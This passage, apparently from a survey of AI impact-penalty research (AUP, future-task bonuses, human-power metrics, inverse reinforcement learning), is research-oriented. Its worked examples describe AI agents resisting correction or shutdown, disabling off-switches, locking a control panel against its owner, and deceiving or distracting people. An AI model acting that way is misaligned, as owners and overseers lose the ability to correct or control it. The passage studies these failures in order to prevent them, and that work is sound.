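The inverse reward is more informative. It gives points for the side effect and takes them away at the goal, so the plain agent, which has already caused the side effect, should do well. But the AUP agent can still cause it after the correction and loses only what it would have earned while it waited, about 20 points over ten steps at 2 points each. Because an agent can push a crate into the corner later but can't get it out again, leaving the crate alone loses little if the designers turn out to want it in the corner and is very valuable if they don't.

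An agent that stood still for ten steps would have kept the same options, but the paper doesn't compare AUP with such an agent. It does test a version of AUP without the absolute value, whose formula, as written, rewards the agent for becoming less able to achieve the auxiliary goals. That is the opposite of what the game recommends, yet this version produced the same policies, and the paper doesn't explain why. The results from these two worlds therefore don't show whether AUP's scores came from preserving attainable utility.

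### What the game leaves out

The human in the game reveals the true function completely and at once. In reality, people usually clarify what they want a little at a time. Without full revelation, different abilities are worth keeping, and preserving V̄ isn't enough. Suppose the owners want either a clean floor or a clean machine, with equal probability. The robot needs only half the solvent if they will say which. If they never say, it should clean both, and using half the solvent on something else would halve what it can expect to achieve.

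The assistant in the model also can't influence when the correction comes. It gains nothing by hiding from its operators, because the human's message arrives anyway. A real agent might be able to block the message. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to achieve goals may prevent people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it easily.

AUP penalises gains in ability, but the solution to the game rewards them. The baseline shapes AUP's penalty, but in the game it only makes the formula look like an impact penalty. It has no effect on the agent's choices there, because V̄ after doing nothing is the same whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. The theorems therefore support keeping options open until a correction arrives, but they don't show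 that AUP is the right way to do it.

### Preparing for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had already reached a similar formula in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent does its current task and then an unknown second task in the same environment, starting from the state the first task left. Breaking a vase matters because the next task might be to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to do possible future tasks. Each of these tasks is to reach a particular state, all states are equally likely, and a goal n steps away adds γⁿ to the average. This is roughly a special case of the second theorem, with a uniform prior over reward functions that each reward a single state.

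With a uniform prior, the designers don't have to guess what people want, but each possible outcome gets very little probability. In the earlier example of a tin with enough solvent for thirty jobs, there are about a billion combinations of finished and unfinished jobs. If the robot uses one job's worth of solvent for itself, only the combination with all thirty finished becomes unreachable. The bonus then falls by about a billionth, even if the owners need all thirty jobs done and no other outcome is any use to them.

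#### Interference

A bonus for keeping tasks possible also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the agent may take it away, because eating it would make every future task that involves the sushi impossible. In the paper's smallest example, the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent stops it. With γ = 0.9, the agent stops it unless the prior over future tasks makes the task of reaching the second state at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching the first. The delayed specification game creates the same kind of incentive, because V̄ also falls when other people use things up.

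Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by imagining a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. A future task gives reward only once both agents have reached the goal, so the reference agent's performance limits how much reward the real agent can get. They prove that in a world without chance events, an agent with no current task has no reason to depart from the baseline.

The baseline starts at the beginning because AUP's stepwise version can miss delayed harm. For example, suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door.

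The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. In Sushi the event is interference, and in the other worlds it is a side effect. The reversibility agent earns a bonus for being able to return to its starting state. In the last two rows, a neural network estimates the bonus.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
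| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Estimated, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Estimated, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Reversibility fails in the last three worlds because the agent can't return to its starting state however it does the task, so it loses nothing more by doing further damage. The future-task bonus still distinguishes a crate that can move from one that is stuck. But the baseline only stops the agent from being rewarded for gaining abilities, and does not penalise the gains. In worlds without chance events, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which failed the earlier off-switch test.

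Worlds with chance events remain a problem. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone if the person would have come, and should not destroy it if they wouldn't have. Averaging over the two cases doesn't distinguish between them.

She also suggested giving more weight to future tasks that are more likely or more important to people. The paper leaves learning these weights from human feedback to future work. For some robots, designers could estimate them from past jobs. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) tests a robot that takes into account the expected effort of later tasks while it moves blocks between coloured regions. In one case, a short-sighted planner moved an obstructing block into the blue region, then had to move it again when the next task needed that space. The anticipatory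 planner used slightly more effort at the start to put the block where it wouldn't be in the way later. The tasks were drawn at random from a known set, so the prior was easy to specify. Designers of a more general system have no list of everything people might later want from it.

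## Whose ability to achieve goals does the penalty protect?

AUP might let an agent do serious harm even if designers put the exact true utility function in the auxiliary set. AUP measures how well the agent could achieve a goal, but people care about how well they themselves can achieve it. The earlier bounds on errors don't cover this gap, because they also measure what the agent could do.

For example, suppose the owner of a workshop wants it warm, so the true utility function gives 1 point for each step that begins with the heating on. The heating is off and the owner is out. Either the owner or the robot can switch the heating on at a control panel in one step, so with γ = 0.9 the attainable utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for each of them. The robot earns its primary reward by painting, and its paint sets better in the cold, so the robot locks the panel with a code that only it knows.

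| Attainable utility | Panel unlocked | Panel locked |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 9 | 9 |
| Owner | 9 | 0 |

The robot could still switch the heating on as quickly as before, so the penalty for locking the panel is zero. But the robot has no reason to switch it on, and the owner can't.

Protecting the robot's ability to achieve goals also protects its owner's if the robot goes on to do what the owner wants. In the delayed specification game, the assistant maximises the true utility function as soon as it learns it, so its abilities serve the human. Turner has argued that SafeLife is similar, because people could act on a SafeLife level only through the agent. The difference between the agent's ability and people's ability matters when people act for themselves, or when the agent won't follow later instructions.

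### From the agent's power to people's ability

In an online discussion of AUP, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that if impact on people is a change in the utility they can attain, a penalty meant to prevent catastrophes should respond to such changes. But the penalty restricts the agent's ability to pursue its own utility function, which differs from people's, or there would be no need for a penalty. Shah asked why that restriction should leave people able to pursue their own.

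Shah thought that if the agent has little power, everyone else might be able to pursue their goals about as well as if it weren't there. But he doubted that this would hold unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

TurnTrout (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, proposed a link of this kind: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. The conjecture rests on the claims that people's long-term attainable utility stays fairly high as long as they keep control over the future, and that an agent will realistically take control from them only to gain power for its own goal.

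Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are fragile, but thinks people's ability to achieve them is much sturdier. People who still have time and resources can make up for most losses elsewhere.

If the conjecture is true, designers can prevent most catastrophes by removing the agent's incentive to gain power, without knowing what people want. Turner acknowledges exceptions, such as an agent that might value harm for its own sake or might trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid.

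Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of this with proofs that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and keeps it switched on. Power therefore helps with most goals, but this doesn't show that catastrophes rarely happen without power-seeking. Turner also writes that he has no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

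### Penalising gains at the agent's own task

Turner worried that a very capable agent could evade a penalty based on auxiliary functions. It might become far better at its own task while its measured ability on every auxiliary function stayed the same. He therefore proposed replacing the auxiliary set with the primary reward. An agent seeks power in order to earn more primary reward, and it can't become better at earning that reward without raising its attainable utility for it. His final version of the penalty is

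Penalty(s, a) = λ × max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

V_a is the primary reward the agent can expect from the state after action a, and V_∅ is the primary reward it can expect from the state after doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent loses by wasting one step. The formula doesn't count losses because a cautious agent will often give up some ability to earn its primary reward, and Turner didn't want to discourage that.

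This penalty would need no value learning. The function inside it would be the primary reward, which the agent has without error because the designers wrote it, even if it represents what people want badly. But the penalty protects people only if the agent's ability to earn that reward rises and falls with the harm it could do them.

Turner tried the formula in the Correction grid world, where an agent can disable its off-switch. The agent left the switch alone when λ was above 0.125, whereas AUP with a one-step comparison had needed a λ above 1. The agent also no longer received a penalty for reaching its goal. Krakovna objected that Turner had tested the formula only there, and that the formula couldn't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle.

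Her example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If the AI carelessly lets a virus escape, that may cause a pandemic, but the pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses. The formula would penalise this AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing a pandemic. An agent's influence may also pass to other systems whose abilities the penalty does not measure.

### Can an agent optimise a goal without becoming better at it?

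Shah also argued that the idea behind the proposal isn't well defined. Optimising something means acting over time to increase it as much as possible, and becoming more able to optimise it means acting now so that one can increase it more later. The only actions that optimise it without adding to that ability are those that increase it immediately. An agent limited to such actions would be short-sighted and therefore of little use.

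Turner replied with the example of a factory manager whose boss asks for a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also thought there was an obvious difference between making ten paperclips a day and making ten a day after taking over the planet.

Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because the boss has named the forbidden things, and he was unsure even about those. He couldn't tell whether the manager would be increasing capacity by repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours or finding better steel to reduce defects. He was even less sure what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it.

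A short calculation, which comes from neither of them, shows that Turner's formula doesn't distinguish repairs from upgrades. Suppose a robot's machine earns it 1 point per step, which is worth 10 points in total with a discount factor of 0.9. It can spend one step on an upgrade and then earn 3 points per step, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it does nothing for a step, it can still upgrade afterwards, so its attainable utility remains 27. Upgrading raises this to 30. Wasting a step loses 2.7 points, so the penalty for upgrading is λ × 3 / 2.7, or 1.11λ.

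Now suppose no upgrade is available and the machine is broken. A one-step repair raises attainable utility from 9 to 10, and a wasted step loses 0.9. The penalty is again 1.11λ. The designers must set λ above 15.3 to prevent the upgrade, but the robot stops repairing its machine once λ exceeds 8.1.

Turner said Shah's questions were good and accepted that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He still thought the intuition behind them was sound, though the equations don't yet capture it.

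### Errors in either direction

Standard AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals, so an agent that evades shutdown incurs a penalty. Penalising gains can also protect people's abilities indirectly, because an agent often gains control of something by taking it from someone else. Turner illustrates this with a person who seizes and fortifies someone else's settlement. The new occupant could still give the land back, but the former owner can no longer decide what happens to it.

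In the heating example, locking the panel makes the robot better able to keep the workshop cold. An auxiliary function that rewards cold would register this gain if the penalty's time horizon included the owner's return. Nobody wants the robot to maximise that function, but it could reveal the lock when the true utility function does not.

Penalising both directions also changes the effect an error can have. Suppose an action truly lowers attainable utility by 4, but the approximate function gives the wrong figure. The table shows what three designs would add to the agent's reward, leaving out λ and the scale.

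| Error in the measured change | Measured change | AUP | Penalty on losses only | Reward for raising ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| −4 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

AUP misses this loss only if the error roughly cancels the true change. A penalty on losses alone misses it whenever the error is 4 or more. A design that rewards gains does worst, because the agent gets a bonus for doing harm and so has a reason to look for such errors.

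AUP provides this protection but produces more false alarms, because an error in either direction adds a penalty to a harmless action. AUP would also penalise the robot for mending a broken heater.

### What people expect to attain

The penalty could measure the owner's attainable utility instead of the robot's. The designers would then have to decide whether to preserve what the owner can actually attain or what the owner expects to attain.

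John Wentworth raised this problem in a comment on TurnTrout's 2019 post. A person's utility function depends on things in their model of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may care how happy the ghosts are. An agent that preserves this person's expected attainable utility succeeds as long as the person can still come to believe that many ghosts are happy. Wentworth concluded that preserving expectations "leads directly to deceit". Preserving actual attainable utility avoids this, but it is unclear what would preserve the attainable happiness of ghosts.

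The problem also arises without ghosts. Suppose the robot breaks the heater while the owner is out. The owner still expects to be able to warm the workshop, so their expected attainable utility stays at 9. If the robot reports the damage, that value falls to 0. A penalty on changes in the owner's expectations would punish the robot for reporting the damage but not for causing it.

TurnTrout agreed and added an example. Suppose a person is driving towards a cliff and is about to realize it. Realizing it would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so a clever AI that foresees this might distract them. TurnTrout accepted that the definitions weren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective. AUP instead measures the agent's own abilities, in the hope that the agent won't obstruct people. Nayebi's design has another safeguard, a separate score for honesty.

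### Rewarding an agent for what others can do next

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built other agents into the objective. In their basic model, an agent does its job alone, and others then use the same environment. The agent has a set of value functions V, each of which gives how well someone will do from the state it leaves behind, and a probability P(V) for each. Its reward is

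α₁ × its own reward at each step, plus γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state) on the last step

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. A value function can describe someone whose abilities differ from the agent's, and it need not assume that they will act optimally. If the formula used the owner's value function, the robot would lose reward for leaving the panel locked.

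Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a grid world where agents collect wood and a hammer to make a box in a locked factory that has only one key. When α₂ was 0, the agent kept the key when it left, so the next agent couldn't make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent put the key back. With a large α₂, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent, though this left it considerably worse off.

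In another version, both agents were present at once and the second followed a fixed routine:

| α₂ (with α₁ = 1) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent go first |

The design also works with only a rough idea of what others need when a small courtesy makes a large difference to them. In this example, returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90. With α₂ at 0.5, the first agent returns the key if it expects to save the second more than 2 points, so it could underestimate the benefit by a factor of nearly 45 and still return the key.

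Errors of scale can matter more. In a third test, one agent lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through its garden. With a coefficient of 1 for that agent, the acting agent took a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too. If the designers had recorded the loss as 200 points instead of 20, a coefficient of 1 would have had much the same effect. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that choosing the coefficients may be hard.

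The design therefore requires information about what others want, how strongly they want it and what they are likely to do. The paper does not settle how to obtain this information, and warns that designers who get it wrong may mistakenly believe that the agent's policy helps people. The basic formula also uses the value functions directly, so the agent gains by reaching a final state whose value they overestimate, as an ordinary maximiser would.

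One variant replaces each V(final state) with the lower of that value and the value of the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing for making them better off than they were at the start. In a test where agents took turns playing with a doll, the basic formula led the agent to move the doll closer to most of the others. Under the variant, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of them. The variant limits what the agent can gain from an overrated state, but harm can still go unpenalized if the state is overrated.

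### Counting the goals that people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid guessing what people want. Their robot considers many goals that a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they pursued it. It then calculates

Power = log₂ Σ (probability of achieving the goal)²

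The sum covers all possible goals. A person who can choose freely between a warm and a cold workshop has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the robot locks the panel with the heating off, only the cold workshop remains and the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The measure falls even though the robot doesn't know which temperature the person prefers. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that a person can achieve reliably.

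When combining power across people, the 2025 version gives more weight to those with little power. No amount of extra power for someone who already has a choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice. The robot then favours actions that lead to more human power over the long term.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a proof of concept, a small grid world with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and never learned which one the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

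Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms. They prove that any measure of individual power satisfying these axioms must have the form above, apart from the choice of units and of an exponent greater than 1. They also point out that AUP assesses lost options from the agent's perspective instead of measuring human capability.

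#### Errors in the model of people

The robot doesn't have to learn anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal. The 2025 version includes people's habits, how rational they are and what they expect others to do. The model also makes a deliberately unrealistic assumption that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make binding promises.

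A robot that overestimates how rational a person is will offer them too many options. The best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. If the true β is 2 but the robot thinks it is 3, it will offer 19 options instead of about 6. A short calculation shows that the person will then pick the option they want 29% of the time instead of 60%, and their power will fall from 1.1 bits to 0.7.

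The set of possible goals can be wrong too. The axioms require the measure to treat all goals alike, so the robot can offset the loss of an important goal by making trivial ones possible. Someone who can reliably achieve four goals has 2 bits of power. If the robot takes away the one they care about most and adds two they don't care about, their measured power rises to 2.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could build beliefs about people's actual goals into the measure, but this would bring back the errors of value learning.

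Mistakes about how much people depend on the robot could be more dangerous. In one of their examples, the robot has a pause button and a button that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or thinks they would lose too much power without the robot. A robot that overestimates its usefulness may therefore prevent people from pausing it.

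The robot may also have a reason to deceive people. If they would cooperate better with false beliefs about one another, the robot may encourage those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the difference between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts. The measure doesn't reward the robot for hiding a broken heater, because it uses the robot's estimate of what people will achieve.

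They also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, leading to wishful thinking. Because the robot tries to increase human power, it has a reason to choose actions whose benefits its model overestimates. As a partial safeguard, it favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one.

Heitzig and Potham also mention giving the robot a separate task and forbidding it to let human power fall below its starting level. They don't analyse this version, and they note that the robot may not always be able to comply. Their measure would then serve only as a constraint, so the robot would no longer gain by increasing measured power for its own sake. But an overstated benefit could still offset a real loss in the measured total, leaving the robot free to cause that loss.

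## How much value learning does an impact penalty need?

How much information about human values an impact penalty needs depends on what it has to prevent. It may need none if it only has to stop an agent from taking control. A rough idea of which things matter is enough to prevent many ordinary side effects. Preventing every unwanted side effect takes nearly as much information as an agent would need to pursue people's values directly. But current methods of learning what people want from their behaviour can't guarantee even rough accuracy if their model of that behaviour is slightly wrong.

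### The case for using no values at all

In 2018, Turner proposed that an impact measure should be value-agnostic, along with other properties, meaning that an agent could calculate it without knowing what people want. Counting the states an agent can still reach meets this requirement, but training a neural network to score how much "bad change" has happened does not. By 2020, Turner no longer endorsed using his list of properties to grade impact measures.

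His first reason was that designers want a penalty in case value learning fails. If the penalty also relies on value learning, one failure can disable both. Turner accepted that a measure could rely somewhat on a vaguely correct account of preferences, but said the measure would then be at least as wrong as that account.

This is a serious problem if the primary reward and the penalty come from the same learned function. Suppose a learning method has a one in ten chance of missing the value of a clean floor. If designers use its result for both the reward and the penalty, there is a one in ten chance that nothing protects the floor. If they instead use a separate method for each, with the same error rate and independent failures, the chance is one in a hundred. Designers can also write down some knowledge by hand, such as that vases matter. If the penalty is a plain sum over auxiliary functions,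 adding another function can only raise it, so a badly learned function may make the agent too cautious but can't remove the protection the others provide.

Turner's second reason was that a robust penalty based on values would be as hard to build as an aligned agent. If a measure captured everything people consider bad and identified which changes were good, designers could simply tell an agent to minimise it.

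A penalty based on partial knowledge doesn't meet these conditions. A measure that covers people, pets and furniture can prevent a lot of damage, but an agent that only minimised it would not pursue everything people want. AUP takes absolute values, so it penalises good changes as well as bad ones. An agent that only minimised AUP's penalty could get a perfect score by doing nothing. A penalty can therefore use some information about values without solving alignment, but it will miss some harms.

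### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah doubts that an impact penalty can work without drawing on human values. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (able to allow the agent to do valuable work) all at once. He thought researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and said little about usefulness.

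Shah illustrated this with a deliberately bad measure. Suppose the agent's utility is at most 1, doing nothing scores 0, and every other course of action incurs a penalty of 2. The agent will always do nothing. Shah argued that this measure had nearly all the properties on Turner's list. The list didn't require the agent to get anything done.

An example that is not Shah's shows how the conflict arises. A robot earns 1 point if it delivers a part by a route that breaks a vase, and 0.9 if it avoids the vase. Either way, it also makes N changes that nobody minds, such as stirring the air. A penalty that ignores values deducts the same amount w for each change, including breaking the vase. The robot avoids the vase only if w is above 0.1, and it moves only if N × w is below 0.9. Both conditions can hold only if N is at most eight, and a real robot changes far more than eight things.

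AUP can avoid this conflict, because stirring the air may have almost no effect on what the agent can attain. This works as long as the changes people care about are also the ones that affect the agent's abilities.

Shah argued that if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, the Go program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values can't forbid AlphaGo in that world and allow it in ours. Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. He thought that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that a measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the agent does.

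Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that people may have goals that, once violated, allow no recovery, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a simulation. Turner doubted that people's basic preferences take this form, because a single instance anywhere in the past would then have partly ruined the universe for ever. He thought people want as little suffering as possible. Wei Dai answered that designers might want to avoid being responsible for such suffering, and that a superintelligent AI could cause worse forms of it than any in history. Turner accepted that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations.

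AUP can represent a goal of this kind with a function that gives 1 point per step until the event happens and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the event lowers the function's attainable utility from 10 to 1 or less. But the attainable utilities of other auxiliary functions may not change, so the designers would have to know about the goal to include a function for it.

Krakovna agrees with Shah, and said on AXRP that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly whose flapping changes all of next year's weather with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both make the world very different, but only the second seems to count as a side effect, perhaps because people care about the city. Krakovna did not think it was very important for a measure to be value-agnostic, since designers can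 include information about preferences in how the measure represents the world or how it weights different options.

### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) proposes a smaller test, in which a robot can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket holds ordinary water, nobody minds and anyone can refill it. But if it holds the bathwater of someone's late husband, refilling it would not undo the loss, even though the two spills are physically almost identical.

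Suppose the robot can refill the bucket in one step and the discount factor is 0.9. Each function below gives 1 point for every step that begins with its condition met.

| Auxiliary function | Value of doing nothing | Value of kicking the bucket | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket is full of any water | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| The bucket holds its original water | 10 | 1 | 9 |

If the penalty averages over both functions, it is 4.95 for every bucket, so no value of λ will make the robot careful with the widow's bucket but not with an ordinary one. The designers have to weight the functions differently for each bucket, and the right weights depend on how its owner feels about it.

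One commenter considered whether later consequences could show which water matters. If an industrial process needs water with an exact salt content, spilling it may shut down a factory, which is a much larger physical change than the spill itself. But the commenter noted that some later effect still has to count as significant. Spilling the bathwater may have no large physical effect.

Krakovna suggested two remedies. Designers can lower λ if the robot has to get past the bucket to put out a fire, and they can also give more weight to the auxiliary functions that people care about. A lower λ reduces the protection for everything on the way to the fire, so only the second remedy can distinguish one bucket from another.

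Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. Turner wanted to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they could still get it to do what they want. He wasn't trying to work out from the state of the world which changes matter to them. Another participant replied that the objection remained, because a value-agnostic measure can't distinguish valuable water from ordinary water. Turner's approach would let the widow tell the robot to avoid her buckets in future, but she would already have lost this one.

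### Simplified preferences

In another post, Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs some information about human preferences, but that a simplified version of those preferences is enough.

To show that some value learning is needed, he imagined an AI that can either turn on a yellow light or start a nuclear war. A utility function could give 100 points if the room has no yellow light during that hour, and an astronomically low score if it has one. This function would make starting the war the low-impact choice. The function is absurd, but rejecting it requires a judgement about values. Penalising irreversible changes doesn't avoid this judgement, because every action has some irreversible physical effect. Someone still has to decide which effects are important and how large a change is acceptable.

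Armstrong argued that simplified preferences are enough because people disagree much less about what a low-impact agent should do than about morality. People of almost any political or moral outlook would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about air currents. These instructions don't settle what a good future would look like, so he concluded that low impact is strictly easier to specify than a utility function that is safe to maximise.

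The delivery example shows how rough these preferences can be. If the vase and the trivial changes have separate weights, the robot goes round the vase whenever the vase's weight is above 0.1 and the trivial changes add up to less than 0.9. If the correct weight for the vase is 1, the designers can set it nearly ten times too low and the robot will still protect it. This penalty tolerates large errors in how much things matter, but not omissions, since the robot breaks the vase if the designers leave it out.

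Turner objected that Armstrong had confused utility with attainable utility. That distinction alone doesn't solve the problem, because the yellow light also permanently lowers the attainable utility of the absurd function. Putting all the functions on the same scale would help. Suppose each attainable utility runs from 0 to 1, and the auxiliary set contains the absurd function and 99 others that can't be achieved without living people. Turning on the light then lowers the total by at most 1, while a war could lower it by 99. But someone has to choose the functions and the scale, which introduces some information about values.

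Shah found Armstrong's argument similar to his own worry about impact measures, but wouldn't apply it to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. He compared the argument to "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works for every conceivable problem. Researchers still solve real problems because those aren't arbitrary, and an AI with sensible concepts would probably not consider the yellow-light function reasonable. Armstrong replied that designers need at least a partial definition of "reasonable". Shah thought they could reason about it informally and be justifiably confident of a good outcome, though not confident that the chance of failure was below one in a billion.

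Krakovna's position is between Turner's original requirement and full value learning. She thinks an impact measure may use information about preferences as long as it needs less than value learning in general, and Armstrong said he fully agreed. On AXRP, however, she wasn't sure that getting this partial information would be easier than solving value learning. She also suggested that a separate low-impact term might make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

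### Catastrophes and ordinary side effects

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a penalty should do. Turner distinguishes between preventing an agent from seizing power and penalising side effects in general. He thinks a clean solution to the first problem, if one exists, won't require a model of what people value. His attempt at such a solution was to penalise gains at the agent's own task.

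He expects a full solution to the second problem to require information about values, for two reasons. First, some effects are worse than others only because of what people care about, as when a vehicle has to choose between hitting pigeons and hitting cats. Second, some effects are too far away to change the agent's abilities much. If an auxiliary function rewards the agent for standing next to an intact vase 100 steps away, the attainable utility for that function is at most 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003, so the penalty for causing that vase to break is close to zero.

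The commenter who raised the pigeon example thought that even the first problem needs a richer model. In this commenter's view, the desire for power becomes catastrophic when parties with different goals interact, so designers need a way to compare the parties' power. Turner thought it would be enough for the AI not to gain much power. But that wouldn't prevent every catastrophe, as Krakovna's escaped virus example showed.

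### How accurately can designers learn what people want?

If designers need information about values, they can try to infer it from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This requires a model of how people act on their preferences. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ\*), where Q\* is its action value and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

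All such models are wrong to some extent. For example, most assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a large body of research suggesting that people don't. Learning the model from data along with the preferences doesn't easily solve the problem. The same paper describes a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if an algorithm learns both from one set of behaviour and favours simple explanations, some badly wrong solutions will always be available to it.

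Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much a small mistake in the model can distort the result. They measured the distortion with one of the STARC distances, which were used earlier to limit regret. The calculation first removes the parts of the two reward functions that can't affect how they rank policies. It then rescales both functions to the same size and halves the distance between them. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the opposite order. A distance of 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated, which is typical of two functions chosen at random.

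Their first negative result concerns small differences between a person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction. For a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, even the smallest difference removes any guarantee that the distance will be below 1. Suppose a person slightly prefers an intact vase to a broken one, so that the action values differ by 0.01. With β = 1, they will spare the vase 50.25% of the time. If they preferred it broken by the same amount, they would spare it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

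Any error in the discount factor, however small, also removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Suppose a person discounts at 0.9, but the algorithm assumes 0.89. It might infer that the person gets 890 points for entering a side room and loses 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At 0.89, these rewards cancel out, so adding them doesn't change the behaviour the algorithm predicts. At 0.9, the detour loses 10 points, and larger rewards would make this error larger.

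Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how actions affect the world. Suppose a person on a slippery floor tries to step right and is equally likely to move right, diagonally up or diagonally down. A function that gives 1 point for each outcome has the same average as one that gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so we can't tell from the person's behaviour which is correct. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

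These are worst-case theorems, so one contrived pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that designers might get better guarantees if they could exclude such functions without excluding the true one. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also show that small, deliberately chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under further assumptions, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when one of these assumptions holds, and that the proof uses the plain distance between reward functions, which may be small even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. The second objection matters less for a penalty, because a small plain distance limits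 the worst-case error and therefore how much the penalty can change.

In experiments with random environments and a simulated car, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward instead of a better one further away. An algorithm that assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the distant reward was not much better.

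#### Learning the penalty without the reward function

An AUP penalty can avoid some of these problems, as a short derivation shows. AUP needs only the difference in value between acting and doing nothing. If a person is Boltzmann-rational, this difference follows directly from how often they make each choice in the same state:

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| = |ln(P(a) / P(∅))| / β

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and P(∅) is the probability that they do nothing. The designers don't have to infer a reward function, so they need no assumptions about the discount factor or the effects of actions.

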